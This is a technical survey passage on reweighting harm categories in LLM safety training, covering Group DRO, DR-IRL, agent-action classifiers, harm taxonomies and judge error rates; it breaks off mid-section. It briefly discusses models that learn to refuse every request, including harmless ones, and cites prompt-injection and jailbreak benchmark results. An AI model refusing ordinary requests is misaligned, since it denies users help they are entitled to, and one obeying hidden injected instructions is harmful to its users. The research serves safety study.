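*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents DR-IRL, a method that combines equal category sizes with weights that change during training. It uses 1,000 harmful prompts in each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. For each prompt, a language model writes a few short reasoning steps followed by a refusal. DR-IRL then trains one reward model per category by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what to reward from examples of good behaviour. Each reward model learns to score these refusals above the trained model's own replies.

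The seven reward models replace a single one that would have to score every kind of harm on the same scale. With Llama 3.1 8B, they took about 120 GPU hours, compared with about 100 for the single model. The score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.918 to 0.936, and the refusal rate on toxic prompts from real conversations rose from 71.5% to 74.2%.

The next stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. In its name, a group is a set of responses to the same prompt, not a part of the training data. The method samples several responses, scores them, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses that beat the others, and training makes those more likely. DR-IRL multiplies each advantage by two factors. One compares the category's average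 reward gap with outliers removed to the average with them included. The other depends on the individual prompt:

σ(δ) / σ(mean δ in the category)

Here δ is how much the model's reply differs in meaning from the reference refusal, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the mean δ is 0.5, this factor rises from 0.80 for a reply that matches the refusal to 1.17 for a reply with a δ of 1.

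These weights are adaptive, but they aren't based on comparisons between categories. Suppose the mean difference is 0.2 for fraud and 0.8 for self-harm, so the model is much further from the reference replies on self-harm. A prompt with the average difference for its category has a factor of 1 in either category. The other factor also uses only figures from within one category. Group DRO would move weight to self-harm because its mean difference is larger, but the division in DR-IRL cancels the gap between the two categories.

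Cheng and colleagues describe the scaling inconsistently. In one passage they call prompts with a large factor easier and say that harder prompts get less weight. Elsewhere they say the scaling concentrates training on the hardest cases. The formula gives a prompt more weight when the model's reply is further from the reference refusal. If that distance is a fair sign of a bad reply, the scaling is closer to favouring high-loss examples.

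Qwen2 7B's reported StrongReject score rose from 0.516 with ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization to 0.596 with the category reward models, and to 0.880 when the scaling was added. The scaling added far less with Llama 3.1 8B, raising the score from 0.892 to 0.936. The large effect on Qwen2 is odd, because the scaling factors mostly rearrange weight within a category.

Cheng and colleagues also report refusal rates for each of the seven categories, which are more useful than an average for finding the weakest one. DR-IRL had the highest rate in all seven. But it differs from the methods it beat in its data, reward models and scaling, so these results do not show which of the three helped.

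### Balancing safe and unsafe examples

A safety classifier must catch unsafe text without flagging safe text, so the most obvious groups to balance are safe and unsafe examples. Besides sampling by type of risk, *DT-Guard* sets a target ratio of 5.5 safe examples to 4 unsafe and 0.5 borderline. It fixes both sets of proportions before training. None of its experiments removes the balancing, so the effect of the balancing is unknown.

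Later stages of DT-Guard's training adapt to single examples instead of groups. The classifier judges each training example three times. If it is right every time, the example needs no more attention. If it is wrong every time, the example goes into another round of supervised training with written reasoning. If the answers are mixed, the developers pair a right answer with a wrong one for preference training. The F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms into one number, averaged 0.860 before these stages, 0.864 after the extra supervised training and 0.878 after the preference training. A risk type with many hard examples would get more training, but no step checks whether the classifier improves on the type it handles worst.

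Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, use adaptive weights for a classifier that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. An agent might be about to delete a file or send a message, for example. During reinforcement learning, they compare the classifier's accuracy on safe and unsafe actions in each batch. If the gap goes beyond a set tolerance, the less accurate class gets a weight of

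1 + λ × (size of the adjusted gap)

and the other class keeps a weight of 1. A separate factor corrects for unequal numbers. The weights multiply the advantages, so the rewards and the choice of examples do not change. The table shows percentage accuracy for five ways of training the classifier.

| Training | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 21.8 |
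| Reinforcement learning, unweighted | 75.3 | 88.3 | 13.0 |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5 | 76.2 | 8.3 |
| Fixed weights, 1.5 safe and 0.5 unsafe | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive weights | 78.4 | 86.4 | 8.0 |

Fixed and adaptive weights narrow the accuracy gap between safe and unsafe actions equally well, but the remaining gaps run in opposite directions. The fixed weights overcorrect, so the classifier goes from blocking too many safe actions to missing more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. On worst-class accuracy, which Group DRO targets, the adaptive weights are only 0.9 points better, at 78.4% versus 77.5%. A milder fixed ratio might have done as well, but the developer would have had to find it by trial and error.

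On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can be tricked by instructions hidden in what they read, an agent guarded by the adaptive version completed 90.7% of its legitimate tasks, up from 85.3% with the unweighted version. But the attack success rate also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

Unlike weighting losses, weighting advantages has no effect when every sampled answer about an action is equally wrong. The answers all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero whatever the weight. The model may therefore learn nothing from the examples where a group most needs improvement. DT-Guard's extra supervised training addresses this problem for examples that the classifier always gets wrong.

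Zheng and colleagues also provide some evidence on how far safety training carries over between kinds of risk. They trained one classifier on two sources of risk, malicious users and hidden instructions, and another on the same number of examples from all eight sources in their test set. The first classifier was 74.9% accurate on the six sources it was not trained on, compared with 76.8% for the second and 49.6% for the untrained model. Most of the improvement on those six sources therefore needed no examples from them. If data from other categories help nearly as much, raising a weak category's weight may not be the only or best way to improve it.

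Two other recent papers use similar terms for coarser groups, so neither design can move weight between types of harm, such as from harassment to self-harm. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes "category-aware" rewards with two categories, harmful and harmless prompts. The reward puts safety first on harmful prompts and also counts usefulness and honesty on harmless ones, where a safe but useless reply therefore cannot score well. *RM-OPD* (2026) reweights data domains when training reward models and treats safety as a single domain. Average accuracy on safety tests was 78.6% with the reweighting and 76.1% without it, while code improved by 3.4 points and mathematics hardly changed.

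### When the groups are people

Group-robust preference optimisation does compare all its groups with one another, and it applies Group DRO directly to preference training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, designed it for people who disagree about which response is better. Average-loss training would mostly follow the largest group. Their version minimises the highest DPO loss over the groups. For one pair of responses, the loss is

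−log σ(β × h)

where β is a constant and h is the log of the better response's probability divided by its probability under the starting model, minus the same quantity for the worse response.

Each training step draws a pair from the pooled data, so small groups come up rarely. To compensate, the algorithm multiplies the loss by N/N_g, the total number of pairs divided by the number in that group. It uses this scaled loss in the exponential weight update, then updates the model with the same scaling and the new group weight. The weights depend on the losses accumulated over the whole run. Ramesh and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee similar to that of Sagawa and colleagues, also for convex losses. The guarantee covers training a model's final layer alone, but not full fine-tuning.

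The experiment on real data used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer was the better response, and a randomly picked other answer was the worse one. The experiment trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with a squared-error alternative to DPO. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss, a higher worst-country accuracy and a smaller spread between countries than ordinary preference training.

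The weights rose on the second and fifth groups, where the model had been least accurate before preference training. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions, and China had the least, with 309. Weighting by inverse frequency would then have moved weight away from Japan, one of the two least accurate groups. In simulations with equally large groups of different difficulty, inverse-frequency weighting had no effect, while the robust method still lowered the worst-group loss. Ramesh and colleagues add that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are both balanced and about equally hard.

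They suggest the groups could also be topics, such as helpful and harmful examples or different school subjects. The algorithm would run unchanged with harm categories as the groups, but it would solve a different problem.

People in different countries can prefer different answers to the same question, so the method adds the group's name to the prompt to let the model learn one answer for each group. Harm categories don't need this, because a request for help with fraud should normally get the same response whoever sends it. Adding the category's name would also be risky, since the model might come to rely on it and real requests arrive without one. A developer should use the category labels only to compute the weights.

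Harmless requests would need groups of their own. In the survey data, a model can't satisfy every country by giving the same kind of answer to everything. But if every group is a harm category and refusal is always the better response, a model could get a low loss on all of them by refusing every request, and the objective would not measure the damage to ordinary users. The harmless groups could contain requests that resemble fraud or self-harm questions, so that refusing them raises the worst-group loss.

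The DPO loss also behaves differently from the log loss on text. Before training, the model is identical to its starting version, so h is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Long and varied self-harm replies therefore do not begin with a higher loss than stock refusals about fraud. This removes much, but not all, of the problem that excess loss was meant to solve. Suppose people often disagree about which of two self-harm replies is better, and 60% of the labels favour one reply. The lowest possible average loss on such pairs is 0.67. If 80% of the labels on fraud pairs agree, their minimum is 0.50. Group DRO would keep adding weight to self-harm after the model had learned all it could from the labels.

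### Excess loss over harm categories

Subtracting a reference model's loss for each harm category would address this. This proposed combination of DoReMi-style excess loss with harm categories appears to have no published test. Existing methods include only parts of it. Corrado and colleagues' AutoMixAlign uses excess DPO loss, but its groups are whole datasets, one of which contains all the harmlessness data. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment uses Group DRO on safety data without a reference model or harm categories. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, give each harm category its own adaptive safety margin.

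The procedure itself would be simple:

1. Label every safety example by harm category, and add groups of harmless requests that resemble each one.
2. Train a reference model on equal shares of all the groups.
3. Start again from the original model, and measure its loss on each group minus the reference model's.
4. Replace negative values with zero, and update the weights by the exponential rule.
5. Train the model with those weights, and repeat the last three steps until training ends.

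This leaves out DoReMi's small proxy model, because safety fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat on the full-size model. Chen, Han and colleagues report that a full training run on a 7-billion-parameter model took less than an hour on four GPUs. A developer could therefore run Group DRO on the full-size model and avoid the doubtful step of transferring data weights from a smaller one. However, people would then use the model trained with Group DRO, and DoReMi's larger proxies did worse than ordinary models of the same size on every domain.

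Small categories would be the hardest part of reweighting. Pretraining domains contain billions of tokens, while a harm category may have only a few dozen examples, many of which may be one-sentence refusals. *DomainPilot* warns that a high loss on a single example can mean that the material is new to the model, contains errors, covers a hard subject or is just short. Comparing the loss with a reference model's would help account for hard subjects. It would help less with label errors if the reference model had memorised the same examples, because its loss on them would be close to zero and the errors would look like material the main model still had to learn.

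A fair test would compare four runs on the same examples: pooled data, equal shares for each category, Group DRO on raw loss and Group DRO on excess loss. It would need to measure the harmful-response rate for every category and the refusal rate for harmless requests. Equal shares would be the main baseline, because they need no reference model and no updates to the group weights. In Pham and colleagues' tests, they also scored at least as well on the harmfulness scale as a random draw at every number of examples.

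## How the definition of a category decides what is protected

Any such test needs a list of groups, and the list limits what Group DRO can guarantee. The worst-group loss bounds the average loss on any mixture of the listed groups, but not on harms outside those groups or on new kinds of request within them. The bound is also weak for small parts of a group. Since losses are never negative, a part that makes up a share s of a group with mean loss L has a mean loss of at most L/s. For example, a twentieth of a category can have up to twenty times the category's average loss.

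### A badly protected subtype in a good category

In an invented weapons category, 95% of the prompts ask about weapons directly and get harmful responses 2% of the time. The other 5% present the weapon as a repair job and get harmful responses 60% of the time. The category's harmful-response rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 1.9% + 3% = 4.9%

The only other category, fraud, has a rate of 8%. For simplicity, suppose training uses these rates as the losses, with equal starting weights and a step size of 10. If the rates stay constant, fraud has 96% of the weight after ten updates and weapons has 4%. The repair prompts make up a twentieth of the weapons category, so Group DRO cuts their share of the total weight from 2.5% to 0.2%, even though they are by far the worst-protected prompts in the data.

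If training then brings fraud's failure rate below 4.9%, weapons becomes the worst category and gains weight. But the model can lower the weapons average without improving on the repair prompts. If it no longer failed on any of the direct prompts, the category's failure rate would fall to 3%, with the repair prompts still at 60%.

Splitting the category solves the problem. The groups then have rates of 2%, 60% and 8%, and the first update alone puts 99% of the weight on the repair prompts. The hard part is knowing where to split, because 4.9% does not look alarming. (Researchers call this problem hidden stratification.)

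*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that could help find such subtypes. A language model proposes common subcategories of a harm, such as severed body parts within violence. A classifier checks each unsafe conversation against all of them, and if none applies, a language model proposes a new one. The researchers use the subcategories to write stricter and looser versions of a safety policy. A developer could instead measure the harmful-response rate on each subcategory and split the worst off into separate categories.

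### When groups become too small

Splitting categories can also make groups too small. Suppose a mislabelled example has a loss of 6, while every other example has a loss of 0.2. In a group of 400, the mislabelled example raises the mean to only 0.21. In a group of four, it raises the mean to 1.65, and Group DRO could focus on one wrong label for most of the run. If every example were its own group, the method would minimise the loss on the worst example. Oren and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they protected arbitrary sets of sentences instead of topics.

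Models also memorise small groups easily. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds runs, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test photographs than on training photographs, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. This was despite a strong penalty on large parameters. To compensate, they replaced each group's loss with

L_g + C/√n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,000 gets 0.04. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the smaller groups did better at the expense of the larger ones.

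The adjustment assumes that a small group needs more training, which is wrong if the group is small because it consists of a few odd examples. With C = 2, a group of four would have an extra 1.0 added to its loss, which is already high because of its bad label.

### Three lists of harms

Published taxonomies divide harm quite differently. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels pairs of questions and answers with 14 categories. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduces CatQA, a test set with 11 categories, each divided into five subcategories of ten questions. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test with 12 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks. The table lists all the categories and matches them roughly by subject.

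| Subject | BeaverTails | CatQA | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement; terrorism, organised crime | Physical harm | Violent crimes |
| Weapons and drugs | Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Illegal activity | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Money and property | Financial crime, property crime, theft | Economic harm; fraud and deception | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property |
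| Computers | – | Malware and viruses | – |
| Hate | Hate speech, offensive language; discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Hate, harassment, violence | Hate |
| Sex | Sexually explicit, adult content | Adult content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes |
| Children | Child abuse | Child abuse | Child sexual exploitation |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | – | Suicide and self-harm |
| Privacy and reputation | Privacy violation | Privacy violation | Privacy; defamation |
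| Politics and false information | Controversial topics, politics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | Political campaigning | – |
| Advice | – | Tailored financial advice | Specialised advice (election, financial, health, legal) |
| Other | Non-violent unethical behaviour; animal abuse | – | – |

The lists differ partly because they came from different sources. Bhardwaj and colleagues took their categories from uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, which is why tailored financial advice appears on the same list as child abuse. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, says that AILuminate's hazards focus on activities that are usually illegal.

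Some dashes in the table mark subjects that a taxonomy covers only within a broader category. CatQA includes self-harm as one of five subcategories of physical harm, alongside assault and weapon making. If a model failed on four of the ten self-harm questions and on none of the other 40, the failure rate would be 40% for self-harm but only 8% for physical harm. BeaverTails also has no separate category for cybercrime, which was among the worst-protected categories in the HarmBench results. Its instructions to annotators put hacking in the same category as pickpocketing and tax evasion, so good protection against theft could hide poor protection against hacking.

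AILuminate omits some harms altogether. MLCommons excludes bias because it limits the benchmark to harms that can arise from a single response. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, describes the benchmark's subject as product safety, meaning hazards to or from users. AIwire contrasts this with research on AI that becomes too advanced or autonomous. Group DRO with only AILuminate's categories would therefore have no group for an AI agent that evades its operator's control.

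If a taxonomy names a harm but there are no examples of it, that category has no measurable loss, so the update cannot raise its weight. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presents an earlier version of the taxonomy that had 13 hazard categories but tests for only seven.

The amount of data also affects how finely a developer can divide a category. CatQA has 50 questions per category. The larger version of BeaverTails has 14,774 training examples of privacy violations alone, according to *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024). Some related datasets use more categories or add a second level of categories. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses BeaverTails together with PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 19 categories. *SGM* (2025) uses a version of BeaverTails with images,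 which has nine primary and 20 secondary categories.

### One request in three taxonomies

A user might ask how to persuade an elderly parent to put their savings into the user's investment scheme. The request looks the same whether the scheme is legitimate or fraudulent.

In BeaverTails, the request could count as financial crime, which includes fraud and pyramid schemes. It could also count as non-violent unethical behaviour, because the annotators' instructions give the example of deceiving parents in legal ways. In CatQA, it could fall under investment scams (economic harm), scamming (fraud and deception) or personal investment advice (tailored financial advice). In AILuminate, it could be a nonviolent crime or specialised advice.

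The choice of category also affects other requests. If the model handles this kind of request badly, its category's loss rises and every other example in the category gains weight. That would mean extra training on car theft and market manipulation if the request is classed as financial crime, or on health and election questions if it is classed as specialised advice. The other examples can also hide the failure. Non-violent unethical behaviour includes pranks and plagiarism, and if the model does well on those, the category may never have the highest loss.

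### Examples with more than one label

BeaverTails avoids some of these choices by letting annotators assign several labels to one example. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between the labels for hate speech and discrimination. The labels for violence and non-violent unethical behaviour are also correlated, because the violence category includes helping with crimes that need no physical force. The annotators' instructions list money laundering under both financial crime and organised crime.

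Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm takes one group per example, so a developer has to decide how to handle examples that don't fit exactly one group. In an invented dataset, 50 examples are labelled only as hate speech, 50 only as discrimination and 50 as both, and another 100 are about fraud. The loss is 0.2 on examples labelled only as hate speech or only as discrimination, 1.0 on those with both labels, and 0.6 on fraud. All groups start with equal weights, and the losses stay constant. The table shows the total weight on the 50 examples with both labels, at the start and after ten updates with a step size of 1.

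| What the developer does with the 50 examples | At the start | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in both categories | 33% | 33% |
| Counts them only as hate speech | 17% | 25% |
| Merges the two categories | 17% | 7% |
| Gives them their own group | 25% | 98% |

If examples with both labels count in both categories, hate speech and discrimination each have a mean loss of 0.6, the same as fraud, so the weights do not change. Each example with both labels gets weight from both categories, so it counts twice as much as an example with one label. Merging the two categories averages the 50 hard examples with 100 easy ones, which lowers the mean loss to 0.47, so weight moves to fraud. Putting the examples with both labels in a separate group shows their high loss immediately, but 14 categories have 91 possible pairs, and many of those groups would be tiny.

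Merging categories can also group harms that have little in common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) merges BeaverTails categories to make test sets for a method that detects unfamiliar text. One set combines discrimination with hate speech, and another combines sexual content with drugs and weapons. These sets suit that purpose, but if a developer used the second as a training group, good protection against sexual content could hide poor protection against weapons.

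Combining whole taxonomies can also give some harms extra weight. Putting the BeaverTails and CatQA lists together gives 25 groups, with privacy, child abuse and adult content each appearing twice. The duplicates do not affect the worst-group loss, because repeating a number does not change the maximum of a list, but they do affect the weights. If all groups start with equal weight, privacy begins with 8% of the total and animal abuse with 4%, and privacy would keep its double share if all the losses were equal.

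CatQA labels a question, while BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer. In BeaverTails, an answer that removes the risk makes the pair safe, so the pair has no harm category even if the question was about fraud. Safety fine-tuning needs these safe answers, and a developer who wants to weight them by category has to label the questions separately or copy the label from an unsafe answer to the same question.

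### Groups that do not name a harm

A developer can also find the groups automatically. A language model turns each example into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar numbers. Clustering might separate the repair prompts from the other weapons prompts even if nobody had thought to make them a group. But it might also sort examples by length or writing style, which may have nothing to do with where the model fails. The developer still has to choose the number of clusters and faces the same tradeoff, because using more clusters hides fewer subtypes but leaves fewer examples in each group.

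Training can also ignore groups and minimise the mean loss over the share α of examples with the highest loss. No subset that makes up at least α of the data can then have a mean loss above this value, whether or not anyone has named the subset. If weapons and fraud have equally many examples, the repair prompts are 2.5% of the data, so α would have to be 2.5% or less to protect them. Most of the garbled and mislabelled examples are also likely to be in the 2.5% with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues chose named groups partly because protecting against such a broad range of mixtures can mean training a model for implausible ones.

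Panaganti and colleagues group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program records whether at least one is correct. It averages these results over the problem's recent appearances and uses the average to sort problems into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A problem changes bins only when its average crosses a boundary by a set margin, which keeps random variation from moving it back and forth. Each training step then has four parts:

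1. Compute the mean loss in every bin.
2. Add it to a running average in which the new value counts for 12%.
3. Calculate a multiplier for the bin, exp(0.65 × running average), with a maximum of 15.
4. Multiply the advantages of the bin's problems by this number and update the model.

The method raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion. Panaganti and colleagues used ten bins in most experiments. About six worked best in some early tests, but they do not consider this settled. They warn that the estimated success rates can be noisy early in training, which puts problems in the wrong bins.

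The bins with the most failures did not always get the most weight. Early in training, the weights favoured problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem in the data, which Panaganti and colleagues call the learnable frontier. This weighting makes sense for mathematics, where the model may not yet learn anything from problems far beyond its ability, but a safety developer cannot leave the worst failures for later.

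For safety data, a developer could sample eight responses to each harmful prompt and sort the prompts into bins by the share of harmful responses. The repair prompts would mostly fall in the higher bins, even if nobody had noticed what they had in common. Prompts that the judge scores wrongly would fall there too, and further training might never move them out. The guarantee would now cover shifts in the proportions of easy and hard prompts, not of fraud and weapons prompts. The developer would still need the named categories to find out which harms had improved.

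### Language and prompt style

Safety can also depend on the language of a request. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Chinese and Vietnamese and used it to test a repair for models that fine-tuning had made less safe. The repair adds a fixed change to the model's parameters. After fine-tuning that trained only a small set of parameters, the repair reduced the unsafe score by 26.2% in Vietnamese and 17.35% in Chinese. After full fine-tuning, it reduced the score by 21.37% in Vietnamese and 24.54% in Chinese. Because the effect differed between languages on the same questions, a developer has reason to measure each language separately and perhaps to treat each as a group.

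A model's safety can also depend on the style of a prompt. MLCommons has a draft test for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The test keeps AILuminate's 12 hazards, adds adversarial versions of the prompts and measures how much safety declines. A developer could define a group for each combination of hazard and prompt style, so that fraud requests written as role-play form their own group.

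Crossing twelve hazards, five prompt styles and three languages makes 180 groups, and 12,000 prompts divided evenly among them would leave about 67 in each. The alternative is 20 overlapping groups, one for each hazard, style and language, with every prompt counted in three of them. The smallest groups would then have 1,000 prompts each, but a failure in one combination could stay hidden. If the model failed on 60% of fraud requests written as role-play in French and on 2% of everything else, the failure rate would be 5.9% for fraud, 3.6% for role-play and 3.0% for French. It seems sensible to measure the crossed groups first and make training groups only of those with high failure rates and enough examples.

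### When the labels are imperfect

Group labels don't have to be exact for Group DRO to help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, the hair-colour task with few blond men. They replaced the gender label with a label for whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four attributes meant to be irrelevant: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Combining the five attributes with the two hair colours gave 64 groups instead of four.

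| Training | Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups (%) |
|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 37.8 |
| Group DRO with 64 inexact groups | 78.9 |
| Group DRO with the four exact groups | 86.7 |

The inexact groups gave about 84% as much improvement as the exact ones. This is encouraging for safety data, where a developer may know only roughly which features of a request cause failures. But wearing lipstick correlates closely with gender in photographs of celebrities. The dataset is also large, with 162,770 training examples, or about 2,500 per group, while a safety dataset of 2,000 examples divided into as many groups would have about 31 in each.

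Random labelling errors also weaken the guarantee only slightly. Suppose 10% of the examples labelled as self-harm are about something else, and the rest are typical self-harm examples. The true self-harm loss is then at most the measured loss divided by 0.9, so a measured loss of 0.45 means a true loss of at most 0.5. Swapping 10% of the labels in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment had a small effect, which is consistent with this calculation.

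In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question and answer were safe, which is a simpler judgment than choosing among 14 categories. Agreement rose by about 15% in quality tests when annotators checked for each of the 14 harms separately instead of making one overall judgment of harm, so a more detailed list can make labels more reliable even though it makes the groups smaller. Annotators probably disagree most about borderline requests, which are often the ones that a model handles badly. If they regularly labelled the repair prompts as harmless household questions, the weapons group would not contain those prompts, and no weight on that group would protect against them.

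## How each category's loss is measured

Group DRO needs a loss for each category at every update, and a developer working with safety data can compute this loss in at least four ways.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log loss | How little probability the model gives to a written safe reply |
| Preference loss | How weakly the model favours the better of two written replies, compared with its starting version |
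| Reward or cost score | How another model rates the replies that the trained model generates |
| Harmful-response rate | How often a judge finds harm in the replies to fresh prompts |

Users see only generated replies, so the harmful-response rate is closest to what a developer wants to reduce. Log loss and preference loss take much less compute because they need no generation and no judge, but the categories can rank differently under them.

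### Low loss with harmful replies

Suppose every safe reply in an invented fraud category is the same 20-token refusal. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.4 and each later token 0.99. The mean log loss is

(0.92 + 19 × 0.01) / 20 ≈ 0.06

which looks excellent. But the model starts the refusal only 40% of the time. If all its other openings lead to working instructions, the harmful-response rate on fraud is 60%.

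The safe replies about self-harm are 100 tokens long and varied. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.98 and each later token 0.5, so the mean loss is 0.69. If only a wrong first token leads to harm, the harmful-response rate is 2%. After ten updates with a step size of 1, Group DRO on log loss would still put 99.8% of the weight on self-harm. Subtracting a reference model's loss could lower the loss for self-harm, but fraud's excess loss could never be more than its mean loss of 0.06. Measuring only the first token would show that the model does worse on fraud, where the loss is 0.92, than on self-harm, where it is 0.02.

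Preference loss can be misleading because it depends only on how the probabilities of two replies change relative to each other. Suppose both replies are refusals, and training lowers the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.05 and of the worse one from 0.3 to 0.001. With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.03, even though the chance that the model gives either refusal drops from 80% to about 5%.

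Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same thing in real models. They had each model write two responses to unsafe prompts from *SORRY-Bench*, then used DPO to make refusals more likely. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. As the loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. If this happened in one harm category, Group DRO on preference loss would reduce that category's weight while the model was refusing less often.

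Pairs of similar responses largely caused the drop in refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike in the model's internal representations, refusal rates rose instead. They do not claim that DPO always lowers refusal rates, and it has often worked well, but a falling preference loss is weak evidence that a category is getting safer.

### Scoring the model's own replies

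A reward or cost score avoids both problems by rating whole generated replies, but scores must be comparable across categories. If each kind of harm has its own reward model, as in DR-IRL, a score of 0.5 may represent quite different amounts of harm for fraud and for self-harm.

The loss used in reinforcement learning is a poor measure of how badly a model does on a category, so the average raw score would be a better signal for harm categories. Panaganti and colleagues set their weights with the loss from Group Relative Policy Optimization, plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In that method, the advantages average to zero over the replies to each prompt. Before the first update on a batch, the loss without the penalty is therefore zero, whether the model always fails on the prompt or never does. This may be one reason their weights did not settle on the hardest problems.

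The harmful-response rate has no gradient, so a developer cannot use it directly as a training loss. But the weight update needs only a number for each category, so the rate can set the weights while log loss trains the model. This requires generating and judging extra responses at every weight update, and it makes the weights depend on the judge. It also loses the convergence guarantees, which assume that the weights and the model's parameters are optimised on the same function.

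### Judges that err more in some categories

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 replies from two OpenAI models. Each reply got a separate rating for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The table combines the paper's error counts with the number of replies people labelled harmful. The last two columns show the weights after ten updates with a step size of 10, assuming equal starting weights and constant rates.

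| Category | Missed harms | False alarms | Harmful, human labels (%) | Harmful, grader (%) | Weight, human labels (%) | Weight, grader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 34 | 23 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 73 | 0.1 |
| Hate | 19 | 49 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Violence | 12 | 118 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 10 | 99.5 |
| Self-harm | 11 | 43 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.1 |

Sexual content is the worst of the four categories according to the human labels and should get most of the weight, but the grader rates it the safest. Under the grader's scores, almost all the weight goes to violence.

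If r is the true rate, m the share of harmful replies that the judge misses and f the share of safe replies that it flags, then

measured rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

When r is small, nearly all the replies are safe, so false alarms can easily outnumber real harms. The grader flagged 9.7% of the replies that contained no violence. Even if the model never produced violent content, the measured rate for violence would stay near 9.7%, and Group DRO would keep favouring violence over any category with a lower measured rate. More training could not lower the rate further, just as it cannot bring log loss below the entropy of the text.

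A developer who knows m and f for each category can solve for the true rate:

r = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

This requires people to label a sample from every category, and to do it again as the model changes. Of the grader's 233 false alarms, 143 were safe text that used alarming words, for example in a refusal or in advice about crisis support. A model that learned to explain its refusals might therefore look more harmful. Adding labelled examples to the grader's instructions did not solve the problem. The test prompts deliberately covered every level of severity, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The ranking is also based on only 18 to 58 harmful replies per category.

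Other judges' performance also varies by harm category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's safety classifier, on harmful prompts. The classifier's F1 score was 0.775 for physical harm but only 0.38 to 0.42 for sensitive information, harmful advice and illicit acts.

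*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models gave the same verdict on a reply after it was translated into other languages. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma 3 27B's safety verdicts scored 0.75 for violence and similar harms but 0.29 for advice in regulated fields and automated decisions. Every judge with a score in both groups scored lower on the second. The low scores on advice are partly due to the measure, which is harsh when one verdict is rare, and most judges rarely called advice unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the others, rated most of the advice unsafe, so replacing one judge with another could turn advice from one of the safest categories into the worst.

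A judge can also refuse to rate a reply. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, one judge's safety filter often blocked it from rating the replies that violated those rights. Suppose 20 of 100 replies in a category are harmful and the judge refuses to rate 10 of those. A developer who leaves out the unrated replies gets a harm rate of 10 in 90, or 11%, instead of 20%.

### When the model has memorised the examples

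Log loss on training examples can be computed without a judge, but it stops being informative once the model has memorised them. Sagawa and colleagues show this on the CelebA hair-colour task. The table gives accuracy on the group of test photographs where the model did worst.

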